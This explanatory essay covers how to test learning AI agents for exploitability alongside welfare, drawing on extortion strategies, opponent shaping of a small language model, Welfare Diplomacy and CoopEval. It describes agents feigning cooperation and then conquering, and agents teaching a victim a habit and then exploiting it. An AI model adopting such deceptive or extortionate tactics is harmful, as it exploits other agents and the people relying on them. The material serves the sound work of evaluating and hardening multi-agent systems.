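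$$s_Y = 3 \cdot \tfrac{7}{11} = \tfrac{21}{11} \approx 1.91, \qquad s_X = 3 \cdot \tfrac{7}{11} + 5 \cdot \tfrac{4}{11} = \tfrac{41}{11} \approx 3.73.$$

Suppose the agent under test is a best responder that earns 3 by cooperating with its own copies. Its deviation gain is −2 against always-defect and +0.73 against the extorter. The shortfall does not detect this kind of exploitation. It is −0.91 against the extorter, which looks like a comfortable pass because the agent earns well above its security value.

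An agent can end up in this position without calculating a best response. Press and Dyson simulated an extorter playing against a learner that changed its strategy in small steps, each of which slightly raised the learner's own score. They used an extortion factor of 5 and made ten runs with different assumptions about which changes came most easily. In every run, the extorter reached its maximum score of 3.94, while the learner got 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this happens with every such learner, but none of the others they tried stopped short of that point either.

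As the extortion factor grows, the extorter's best payoff approaches a limit of 4.33 and the opponent's approaches 1. At that limit, the opponent has no reason to cooperate.

### Refusing, and why the threat may not be credible

A fixed policy that meets Akin's conditions is safe from this, because no opponent can average more than 3 against it. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for "unbending" strategies, against which an extorter also earns less the more it demands. One example always cooperates after mutual cooperation, 30% of the time after being betrayed, 80% of the time after betraying the other player, and 20% of the time after mutual defection. In a long match, its average payoff falls exactly twice as far below the cooperative payoff of 3 as its opponent's does.

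That gives one equation for the two payoffs, and the extorter's strategy gives a second, so we can solve for both. The table compares this refuser with an agent that gives in by always cooperating.

| Extortion factor | Extorter earns if the agent gives in | Agent earns by giving in | Extorter earns against the refuser | Refuser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (a fair split)** | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
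| **2** | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| **3** | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| **5** | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

A greedier extortion factor always raises the extorter's payoff against the agent that gives in and always lowers it against the agent that refuses. An extorter that cares about its own payoff should therefore settle for a fair split with the refuser. But while the extortion lasts, refusing also lowers the refuser's own payoff. At a factor of 3, it earns 1.40, when it could have earned 1.91 by giving in.

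Refusing is worth the lost payoff only if the extorter changes its behaviour. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, but the proposer may be persuaded to offer more next time. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing cannot change how it plays.

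This is why an adaptive agent struggles to make a credible threat to refuse. An agent that always moves towards the best response will stop refusing once it learns that refusing costs money, and an extorter that knows this only has to wait. To protect itself, the agent has to keep refusing even when it would earn more by giving in, so it can't be a best responder.

Experiments with people have had similar results. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against extortionate or generous computer programs. Extortion earned the programs more than generosity when the match was long and the people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*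 (2019), the extorters were people, who were offered a bonus for being competitive. According to Chen and Fu's summary, players who refused to be extorted sometimes gave up resisting, although their occasional defections still lowered the extorters' earnings.

An agent may not need to be completely rigid, however. Chen and Fu also modelled a match in which both sides adapt. Their refuser fixed two of its four probabilities, so that it always continued mutual cooperation and never cooperated straight after betraying the other player. It adjusted the other two to raise its own payoff. It could still enforce a fair outcome, even when it adapted quickly. The result covers simple one-round strategies, and it's unclear how a developer would hold the equivalent part of a language model fixed.

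### Extorting an agent that learns within a match

Press and Dyson defined their extorter with a formula. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that reinforcement learning can discover extortion without one. Their learners were small recurrent neural networks with 128 hidden units, not language models, and the other players were fixed strategies that depended only on the previous round. The game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

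The experiment had three steps:

1. The team trained an agent against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities. It learned to recognise during the match what kind of opponent it had, and to switch to the best response. This is *in-context learning*, in which behaviour changes with the history while the network's weights stay the same.
2. They froze the weights of that agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, steering its adaptation towards cooperation and then taking the larger share.
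3. They took two of these extorters and trained them against each other. Each one's attempts to extort pushed the other towards cooperation, at first within matches and then, as training reinforced the change, from one match to the next.

The second step is the ordinary loop for training an exploiter against a frozen policy. That loop can therefore find extortion, provided the matches last long enough for the tested agent to adapt and for the exploiter to profit afterwards, which may well take more than ten rounds.

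Weis and colleagues ran the whole experiment with two training methods, and the results of the second step differed. With their own method, PPI, the extorter earned about 0.9 a round, which was more than its victim earned but less than the 1.0 each would have earned if both had cooperated. With A2C, a standard method, the extorter earned about 1.25. Relative to the mutual-cooperation baseline of 1.0, only the A2C victim had a positive deviation gain. The researchers could not tell whether PPI had produced a tougher victim or a weaker extorter.

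The third step is surprising because two fixed extorters earn no surplus against each other. If each strategy guarantees its owner three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this point in their comment on *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion of the original paper on the website Edge. The networks avoided this outcome because each could still be influenced. With A2C, though, some runs later fell back to defection.

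Weis and colleagues then combined the steps. Each learner played half its matches against another learner and half against random fixed strategies, without being told which it was facing. With both training methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. The team also tried removing two ingredients separately:

- When they told the learners who their opponent was, the learners ended up defecting against each other. With no need to work out the opponent during the match, they had no in-match adaptation for anyone to exploit.
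- When they removed the fixed strategies, the learners again ended up in mutual defection. (For PPI, this also meant changing the data that the network had learned from before the main training, so two things changed at once.)

On this account, the learners cooperate because each is open to extortion by the other, which makes their cooperation an awkward basis for a safety claim. The extorter in the second step trained against the agent from the first step, so its success does not show how exploitable the final cooperators are. To measure that, a tester would have to freeze one of the final cooperators and train a new extorter against it.

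Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to large models, which also learn in context and are trained on varied data. But this kind of extortion works only to the extent that the agent moves towards a best response, and language models often fail to do that even in simple games. A model that adapts badly might resist an extorter by accident but lose to a cruder opponent.

### Shaping a language model between updates

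An agent whose developer keeps training it on its own matches is vulnerable to a slower form of the same attack. *Opponent shaping* means acting to influence how another agent learns or adapts. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested it with two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters. Each copy gave its move as a single word or letter.

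The victim was an ordinary learner that treated its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Its input was the rules and the previous round, and it updated its weights after every 20-round episode to increase its payoff. The shaper updated its weights only after five such episodes, based on its total payoff over all five. Its input also included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which carried over between episodes. It had no access to the victim's weights or learning rule.

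The team compared each shaped pair with a pair of ordinary learners. These are the average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The chicken payoffs were the same as at the start of this section. The ordinary learners always ended up with one swerving and the other going straight, and they averaged 2 only because either could come out ahead. The shaper quickly stopped swerving and forced the outcome it preferred, as the committed driver does.

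Their prisoner's dilemma paid 4 instead of 5 for betraying a cooperator, so the shaper's 3.96 is almost the maximum. With these payoffs, a fixed extortion strategy would earn less than 3.67 from a best responder, however large its extortion factor, and the victim would still get at least 1. The shaper's victim, a model trained to maximise its own payoff, got 0.10. The two averages imply that it cooperated while the shaper defected in at least 96% of rounds.

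The course of training suggests how this happened. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, and then held its cooperation steady for a while, which kept the victim cooperating. It then slowly withdrew the rest. By then the victim presumably defected so rarely that it had few chances to discover that defecting gave a higher payoff. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the payoffs at the end of training, so their figures don't show whether the victim would eventually have recovered.

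They also varied the victim's initial chance of cooperating from about 75% to about 25%. The shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in every case, and it withdrew its cooperation sooner from victims that started out more cooperative.

To check whether extra information explained the shaper's success, the team gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still earned 1. In chicken, the result depended on the letters the other player used for its moves, which affected how it tended to open. The better-informed player earned 2.60 against 1.38 with the original letters, but 1.00 against 3.00 after the team changed them. Because the count reset each episode, this check does not separate the effect of the shaper's longer memory from that of its slower updates.

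Adapting slowly may be an advantage in itself. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, 2012) found that when two populations evolve in response to each other, extortion benefits the one that evolves more slowly. The shaper updated once for every five updates by its victim.

Shaping can also help the agent being shaped. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6 and left the other player's payoffs unchanged. The shaper taught the ordinary learner to cooperate, and the shaper earned 5.88 while the learner earned 2.86. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer. Two ordinary learners both settled on hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30. When a shaper played with an ordinary learner, both averaged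 3.96. Advantage Alignment relies on the same kind of influence to sustain cooperation.

The team also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. This moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the other player defects. Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in agents trained on summed rewards.

These results come from one very small model, in games with two moves and no conversation. The shaper also needed a long run of matches with its victim, and the team adjusted the learning settings for each game. The results show that the attack can work on a language model, but not how well it would work on a current frontier model.

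### Testing an agent that adapts

A tester first has to find out what will change while the agent is in use. If the agent's weights stay fixed and it carries no notes between matches, it is a fixed policy, even if it reacts strongly within a match. If the developer trains the agent on its matches, or the agent keeps a memory of them, the tester also has to test how it learns.

Testing a frozen copy of a learning agent can be very misleading. Suppose the agent learns the best response to whoever it has been playing. If it is frozen after a long run against always-defect, it will always defect, and every measure in the section on fixed opponents will be zero. The same agent will always cooperate if its long run was against an extorter, and a greedy opponent can then fully exploit it. It is better to restore the agent to the same starting point before each opponent, let it update as it would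 in use, and record both sides' payoffs throughout.

Every opponent pool for such an agent should include at least one committed opponent, such as the extorter with a factor of 3, to test whether the agent will accept a bad split because the alternative is worse. Always-defect cannot test this because it never offers a split. The extorter takes almost no work to add, since it is only a table of four probabilities and an opening move. It should open by cooperating, because after mutual defection it never cooperates first. Otherwise, an agent that opens with defection and rarely experiments might stay at a payoff of 1 per round and appear to resist extortion when it has never discovered the offer. It also makes sense to try several factors, since a slow learner may not notice the small reward that a high factor leaves it.

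The agent's own payoff is a poor guide to the result. Here are the long-run averages for a best responder and for the refuser described earlier, with the tested agent's payoff first:

| Tested agent | Against always-defect | Against the extorter |
|---|---|---|
| **Best responder** | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.91, 3.73 |
| **Refuser** | 0.78, 1.89 | 1.40, 2.20 |

By definition, the best responder earns more than the refuser against both opponents. But the extorter gets 3.73 against the best responder, more than the 3 it could get by cooperating, and only 2.20 against the refuser. If opponents can learn how the agent behaves before choosing their strategy, they will extort the best responder and cooperate with the refuser, which will then earn 3. A developer whose agent will meet such opponents should therefore track the deviation gain as well as the shortfall.

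An agent that learns between matches also needs to be tested against an opponent that acts over several episodes or updates, to see whether someone can teach it a habit and then exploit that habit. Against always-defect, a learner has no reason to pick up a cooperative habit, so it can look safe and still be open to the attack that left the Gemma model with 0.10. A trained shaper gives a thorough test, and a simpler option is a script that plays tit-for-tat for several updates and then defects permanently. A learner that copes well will go back to defecting and recover to about 1 a round. The tester can record how many updates that takes and how much the agent loses in the meantime.

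The agent's behaviour will change in any such test, but the change alone does not count against the agent. In the stag hunt, for example, a shaper changed the learner's behaviour, and the learner earned three times as much as before.

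## Why the test is reported beside welfare

Always-defect passes every test for exploitation but scores only 1 per round against a copy of itself, while always-cooperate achieves the highest possible welfare in self-play but scores 0 against a defector. A developer who selected agents using only the exploitation test or only welfare would end up with one of these two.

### How a few defectors take over

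Suppose agents in a large market meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. A fraction $d$ of them always defect and the rest always cooperate. The average payoffs per round are

$$\text{cooperators: } 3(1-d), \qquad \text{defectors: } 5(1-d) + d = 5 - 4d.$$

Defectors earn $2 - d$ more than cooperators, which is positive for any share $d$ of defectors. If they make up 5% of the market, they earn 4.80 and the cooperators earn 2.85. The market average is still 2.95, less than 2% below full cooperation, so an operator who watched only the average would hardly notice the defection.

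The trouble comes when people copy what works. *Replicator dynamics*, a standard model of this copying, multiplies each type's share of the market at every step by its payoff divided by the market average. The table shows two markets that each start with 5% defectors. The other 95% always cooperate in the first market and play tit-for-tat in ten-round matches in the second.

| Steps | Defectors among always-cooperators | Average payoff | Defectors among tit-for-tat players | Average payoff |
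|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5% | 2.95 | 5% | 2.82 |
| **1** | 8% | 2.91 | 2.4% | 2.91 |
| **2** | 13% | 2.85 | 1.2% | 2.96 |
| **4** | 31% | 2.59 | 0.3% | 2.99 |
| **8** | 91% | 1.27 | 0.01% | 3.00 |

Without defectors, both markets would average exactly 3. But in the tit-for-tat market, a defector earns 1.38 while the tit-for-tat players earn 2.90, so nobody has a reason to copy it. Defecting would earn more only if defectors already made up more than 94% of the market.

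That last figure is also why passing the exploitation test is not enough. A market of only always-defect agents is stable too. Tit-for-tat players who join it earn less than the defectors until they make up about 6% of the market, so its agents can keep earning just 1 a round indefinitely.

### Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure both exploitability and welfare in language models. In the original board game Diplomacy, seven European powers move armies and fleets to capture *supply centres*, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players can exchange private messages before each turn. Since only one player can win, the payoffs always have the same sum, so there are no differences in total welfare to measure.

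Mukobi and colleagues changed three rules:

1. After each winter, a player receives welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its military units.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years.
3. Each player tries to maximise its own points, and nobody "wins".

A player with five centres and two units therefore gets three points that year, and would get five if it disbanded both units. But an undefended centre is easy to capture. The players do best as a group if they divide the neutral centres peacefully and then disarm, as long as they can still deter an attack.

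The team proved that agreeing to disarm can be rational in a simplified version with at least six players, where each starts with one unit and ends up with two centres. Everyone disarms in an agreed year, and the others punish anyone who deviates. In a ten-year game, disarming in the first year gives each player 20 points, and disarming in the last gives each 11. The early agreement is more demanding, because the players have to rearm and coordinate if someone attacks. One date, two years before the end, doesn't work because an attacker can profit when the others have too little time to retaliate.

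For the full game, Mukobi and colleagues measured Nash welfare in self-play by multiplying the seven players' average points per year, and they reported the seventh root of that product. Under the rules, the highest possible result is about 4.84 points a year, when six players hold five centres each and the seventh holds four.

Their measure of exploitability allows for coalitions. Let $N$ be all the players, $\pi$ the tested policy in every seat, and $\mathcal{C}^k$ a list of possible coalitions of $k$ exploiters. Then

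$$E(\pi, \mathcal{C}^k) = \max_{C \in \mathcal{C}^k}\; \min_{i \in C} \Big( u_i\big(\pi_{N \setminus C},\, \pi^{\text{Exp}}_C\big) - u_i(\pi) \Big).$$

The expression in the large brackets is the deviation gain of exploiter $i$, which is what it earns as part of coalition $C$ minus what the same country earns when everyone plays the tested policy. The minimum is the smallest gain among the coalition's members, and the maximum is the highest such minimum across the listed coalitions. The score is positive only if at least one listed coalition makes all its members better off.

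The exploiter combined a script with a trained policy. It began by playing exactly as a GPT-4 agent would, negotiating peace and disarming. Once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or three years had passed, it switched to a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to play standard Diplomacy without messages, and conquered what it could. When it had captured more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disarmed and collected the points. The team had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but that worked much less well.

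GPT-4 had the highest welfare in self-play. It and Claude 2.0 did better than a random policy, but many of the other models matched it or did worse. But a single exploiter could profit at the other players' expense, and the messages and private reasoning show how the GPT-4 agents let this happen. Just after Germany had taken one of England's home centres, England described Germany as keeping to its non-aggression pacts. Austria noted that Germany's aggression was worrying but disbanded its last unit anyway. After Russia had captured everything Turkey owned, Turkey still credited disarmament with maximising its points.

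Two exploiters conquered more of the map than one, but the exploitability score went down because the formula uses the smallest gain among the exploiters. Suppose every country earns 4 points in self-play, a lone exploiter earns 9, and a pair of exploiters earn 8 and 6. The lone exploiter's score is 5. The pair gain 6 points between them, but their score is only 2, the smaller of their two gains. The minimum is appropriate for judging whether a coalition would form, since a player who would lose by joining would not join. But it is a poor measure of the damage a coalition does, so a tester should also report what the remaining players earned. The exploiters also had no way to coordinate, so a pair designed to work together might have scored higher.

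The samples were small because each game used more than three million prompt tokens. Each model played five self-play games, and the team ran only one game for each set of exploiters. They warn that their confidence intervals understate the uncertainty. Taking the best of five single games also biases the one-exploiter score upwards, by about 1.2 standard deviations if all five countries are equally good to play.

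These models are now very old, and later Diplomacy work doesn't settle whether newer ones are as trusting. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets any off-the-shelf language model play with full negotiation, and found that larger models played best. They used the standard game, so their results can't update the welfare scores. King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, which describes language models in a simulated nuclear crisis, offers a hint. In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reliably avoided escalation, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further than it would. This is much the same weakness in a far more recent model, though the evidence is a description of simulated crises rather than a score.

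### CoopEval and the defection of recent models

In simpler games, recent models have tended to show the opposite fault. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. They told each model to maximise its own points. In single-round games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, often cooperated.

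The team then added four kinds of rule that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also includes the records of that partner's former partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public. The plan can depend on who else has delegated.
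- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, they could agree that anyone who betrays a cooperator pays them 2 points. With the payoffs in *CoopEval* (3 for betraying, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being betrayed), cooperating then earns 2 and defecting 1, whatever the other player does.

The models wrote and voted on the mediation and contract proposals themselves. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of rule can support cooperation as an equilibrium, provided that future rounds are likely enough for the rules that depend on them. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the proof doesn't show which equilibrium the models will reach.

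The next table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The second column assumes equal numbers of all six models, and the third shows the result after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. The researchers could not apply these dynamics to reputation.

| Rule | Equal mix of models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
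| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.227 | — |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.321 | — |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without any rule, copying the successful models eliminates GPT-4o and lowers welfare, as it does in the market of always-cooperators. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that fail to cooperate earn less, and copying raises welfare almost to the maximum.

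Averages for individual models show losses that the welfare figures leave out. In all four games, the payoff for mutual defection is also the security value, so a model with a negative score on this scale earned less than it could have guaranteed itself by playing safe. GPT-4o averaged −0.132 without any rule. The other five models all had positive averages and profited from its cooperation.

Contracts produced the highest welfare and the widest spread between models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, although its average has a wide margin of error (0.289 either way). With repetition, the models' averages ranged only from 0.496 to 0.650. So contracts may also have given some models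 the most room to profit from others. None of these matches involved an opponent trained to exploit. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde lists it as an open question whether cooperation can survive stronger agents without exposing weaker ones to exploitation. He also cautions that the ranking applies to these particular versions of the four rules.

Not all recent models defect. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The best predictor of a model's cooperation rate was its developer.

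What a model knows about its opponent may also matter. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that each was playing a copy of itself. The models played one round without communicating, and each was again supposed to maximise its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.6 Luna still got roughly half of the possible gain from cooperation, whereas a Nash equilibrium would have given it none. These models differ from those in *CoopEval*, so what they were told about their opponent may not fully explain the result.

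An agent that cooperates with its copies and defects against everyone else would have high welfare in self-play and pass every test against greedy opponents, but it would never cooperate with another company's agent. To detect this, a tester needs cross-play with cooperative agents from elsewhere.

*The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scores models in self-play on how often they reach the outcome with the highest total payoff and how often they reach a Nash equilibrium. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, no outcome meets both criteria, and a model that always defects gets a perfect score on the second. These scores can't replace the exploitability test because neither involves an opponent that behaves differently from the model.

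### Bargaining and the choice of a third measure

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, compares nine language-model variants with simple scripted bargainers and agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents negotiate over how to divide a set of items that each side values differently. The paper evaluates them on regret, welfare and envy-freeness.

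They treated the choice of agent as a move in a larger game, or *meta-game*, whose payoffs are what the agents earn against each other. An equilibrium of this game is a mix of agents from which no user would gain by switching. An agent's *regret* is how much less it earns against that mix than the best available agent would. A division is *envy-free* if neither side prefers the other's share to its own.

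OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o balanced welfare and fairness best and were the least exploitable. The Gemini and Claude models showed systematic weaknesses against a rigid strategy called Tough. Models made fewer blatant mistakes when their prompts included more strategic advice. These models are all out of date, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

Tough is important because an exploitable agent can have zero regret at an equilibrium. For example, suppose the available agents in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma are always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat. Everyone using tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching. Always-cooperate also earns 30 there and has zero regret, because there are no defectors to exploit it. Everyone using always-defect is an equilibrium too, but there always-cooperate earns 0 when it could have earned 10. A tester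 who had found only the first equilibrium would have no evidence against always-cooperate without adding a hostile opponent.

A tester should also judge fairness over the whole match. In Trust-and-Split, two cooperators give all ten coins to whoever holds the winning hand, so in every round the other agent would prefer its partner's share. Two greedy agents split the coins equally, so neither envies the other. Judged round by round, mutual greed is therefore fairer, even though both agents earn far less. Over a long match, however, the cooperators' shares even out.

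Welfare and exploitation can also rise together. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiation games among over 30 models. As agents became more capable, the two sides created more value, but the stronger agents took more from the weaker ones. Someone who tracked only total value would have seen steady improvement and missed the growing exploitation.

### Mistakes and generous tit-for-tat

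In the tables so far, tit-for-tat seems to do well on both measures. That changes if agents occasionally make mistakes, as a language model might by misreading a message.

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and the two take turns earning 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 each. The next mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, all four outcomes are equally common, however rare mistakes are, so each player averages

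$$\frac{3 + 5 + 0 + 1}{4} = 2.25.$$

If 1% of moves are mistakes, the average falls gradually, from 2.94 over ten rounds to 2.62 over 100.

*Generous tit-for-tat* fixes this by forgiving. It cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and after a defection it cooperates anyway with probability $g$. That makes it easier to exploit. An opponent that defects once gains 2 in that round. If it then cooperates, it loses 3 in the next round with probability $1-g$, because that is how often the agent retaliates. Defecting therefore pays if

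$$2 > 3(1-g), \qquad \text{that is, if } g > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Akin's conditions give the same limit. The table shows long-run averages per round. The second column includes mistakes in 1% of moves, and the other two leave them out for simplicity.

| Forgiveness $g$ | Earns in self-play | Earns against always-defect | Most that any opponent can average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (plain tit-for-tat)** | 2.25 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
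| **0.1** | 2.91 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| **0.2** | 2.95 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| **1/3** | 2.97 | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| **0.5** | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.25 |
| **1 (always-cooperate)** | 2.99 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

Against always-defect, the agent's shortfall is $g$, since it gets 0 instead of 1 each time it forgives. Forgiving one defection in ten is clearly worthwhile in this game, because it recovers almost 90% of the welfare lost to mistakes. Raising $g$ from there to one third isn't worthwhile, because it adds only 0.06 in self-play and increases the shortfall against always-defect by 0.23.

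The safe amount depends on how long matches last. If the match continues with probability $\delta$ after each round, there may be no next round to retaliate in, and the limit becomes $g = 1 - 2/(3\delta)$. *CoopEval* used $\delta = 0.8$, which gives a limit of one sixth. The limit reaches zero at $\delta = 2/3$, the threshold already derived for plain tit-for-tat.

### When punishment destroys welfare

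One objection to rewarding resistance to exploitation is that punishment lowers the players' combined payoff. Always-cooperate and always-defect together earn 5 a round, while tit-for-tat and always-defect average 2.3 a round over ten rounds. The same happens with trained models. In Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split matches, agents trained on summed rewards and their greedy opponents together earned 68.1 a round, while the more robust Advantage Alignment agents and their greedy opponents earned 56.2.

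The objection is correct if the number of greedy agents never changes. When nobody copies success or responds to incentives, punishing does reduce the total. In the first row of the market table, the always-cooperate market has the higher average, 2.95 against 2.82 for the tit-for-tat market. But one step of copying closes the gap, and the tit-for-tat market is ahead from the second step onwards because greed no longer gives agents an advantage there. Punishment lowers the average most when there are many defectors, but it also keeps their numbers down.

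It also matters whether punishing an exploiter lowers the punisher's own score. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a permanent defector is in the agent's own interest. In Welfare Diplomacy, a player that keeps an army to deter attackers gives up a point a year for each unit, while its disarmed neighbours are protected without giving up any. Players therefore have a reason to leave the punishing to others, so a group can be easy to exploit even if all its members know how to respond.

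Some punishments are also needlessly destructive. With mistakes in 1% of moves, two grim players cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before one slips, and almost always defect after that. Their long-run average payoff is 1.03, the same as for two always-defect players who make mistakes equally often. In Mukobi and colleagues' simplified game, milder punishments give higher welfare but require players to rebuild trust.

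A tester can detect an overly harsh agent by planting a mistake. In a ten-round match between two copies, the tester changes one player's first move to a defection and lets both continue normally. Two always-cooperators then average 2.95 a round, two generous players with $g = 1/3$ average 2.85, two tit-for-tat players 2.50 and two grim players 1.15. Without the planted mistake, all four pairs would average 3.

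### Combining the two scores

A developer with many candidate agents eventually has to choose one. Let $W(\pi)$ be the policy's welfare in self-play and $E(\pi)$ its exploitability by whichever measure the tester has picked. One option is to set a limit $c$ and take the policy with the highest welfare under it. Another is to subtract exploitability from welfare with some weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi W(\pi) \;\text{ subject to }\; E(\pi) \leq c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi \big[\,W(\pi) - \lambda E(\pi)\,\big].$$

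The third is to report both numbers and leave the choice to whoever will use the agent.

With a limit on the shortfall, high welfare can't make up for a serious weakness. If the shortfall against always-defect may be at most 0.1, the best choice in the generous tit-for-tat table is $g = 0.1$, and always-cooperate is excluded. A weighted sum with $\lambda = 0.5$ also selects $g = 0.1$, but it gives always-cooperate 2.49 and plain tit-for-tat 2.25, so it ranks a completely exploitable agent above one that is almost impossible to exploit.

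The right weight also depends on the measure. In Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 8.3 less in self-play than the agents trained on summed rewards. They rank higher only if the weight on the shortfall exceeds about 0.95. If the tester instead uses the deviation gain and counts a negative gain as zero, the weight has to exceed about 11.9.

A weighted sum can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies have welfare of 3, 2 and 1 and shortfalls of 1, 0.6 and 0. The second policy beats the first only if $\lambda$ is above 2.5, and beats the third only if $\lambda$ is below 1.67, so no weight selects it. It is selected if we choose the policy with the highest welfare among those with a shortfall of at most 0.6.

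Zero is a bad limit for deviation gain. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a policy whose deviation gain is zero even against a best response must be in equilibrium with its copy, and in every equilibrium of that game both players defect in every round. A limit of zero would therefore accept always-defect but reject tit-for-tat, because an opponent can gain 0.2 a round against tit-for-tat by defecting at the end. A limit slightly above 0.2 would accept tit-for-tat. The tester should compare the limit with the top of the confidence interval, because measurements are noisy and an agent whose measured gain is just under the limit may have a true gain above it.

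For published results, separate reporting is the best of the three, because readers can apply their own limit or weight to the two numbers but couldn't recover them from a single number. They can also discard any policy that is worse than another on both measures without deciding how to weigh one against the other. A limit makes more sense for deciding whether to release an agent, because someone has to say how much exploitation is too much. The weighted sum is most useful in training, where the learning algorithm needs a single reward.

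## Training agents to pass the test

A developer can also use these ideas during training. Piche and colleagues changed the learning rule so that their agents learned to resist greed while playing copies of themselves. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) instead included an exploitability score in the reward, much like the weighted sum in the previous section.

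### The Advantage Alignment update

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if its advantage over the comparison matches is positive. Advantage Alignment, in the version that Piche and colleagues adapted for language models, adds a term that depends on the partner too. The credit for agent 1's move in round $t$ is

$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\,A_t^2\,H_t, \qquad H_t = \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1.$$

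Here $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ are the two players' advantages in that round, and $H_t$ is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages. The discount $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so recent rounds count more, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The derivation assumes that the partner chooses moves with higher expected payoffs more often, so an agent can influence its partner by changing what the partner's moves earn.

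The sign of the extra term depends on how the match has gone for the agent and on whether its move helped the partner:

| Agent's earlier results | Move helped the partner | Move hurt the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than usual** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Worse than usual** | Less likely | More likely |

So the agent learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment, although nobody labels any move as cooperation or defection.

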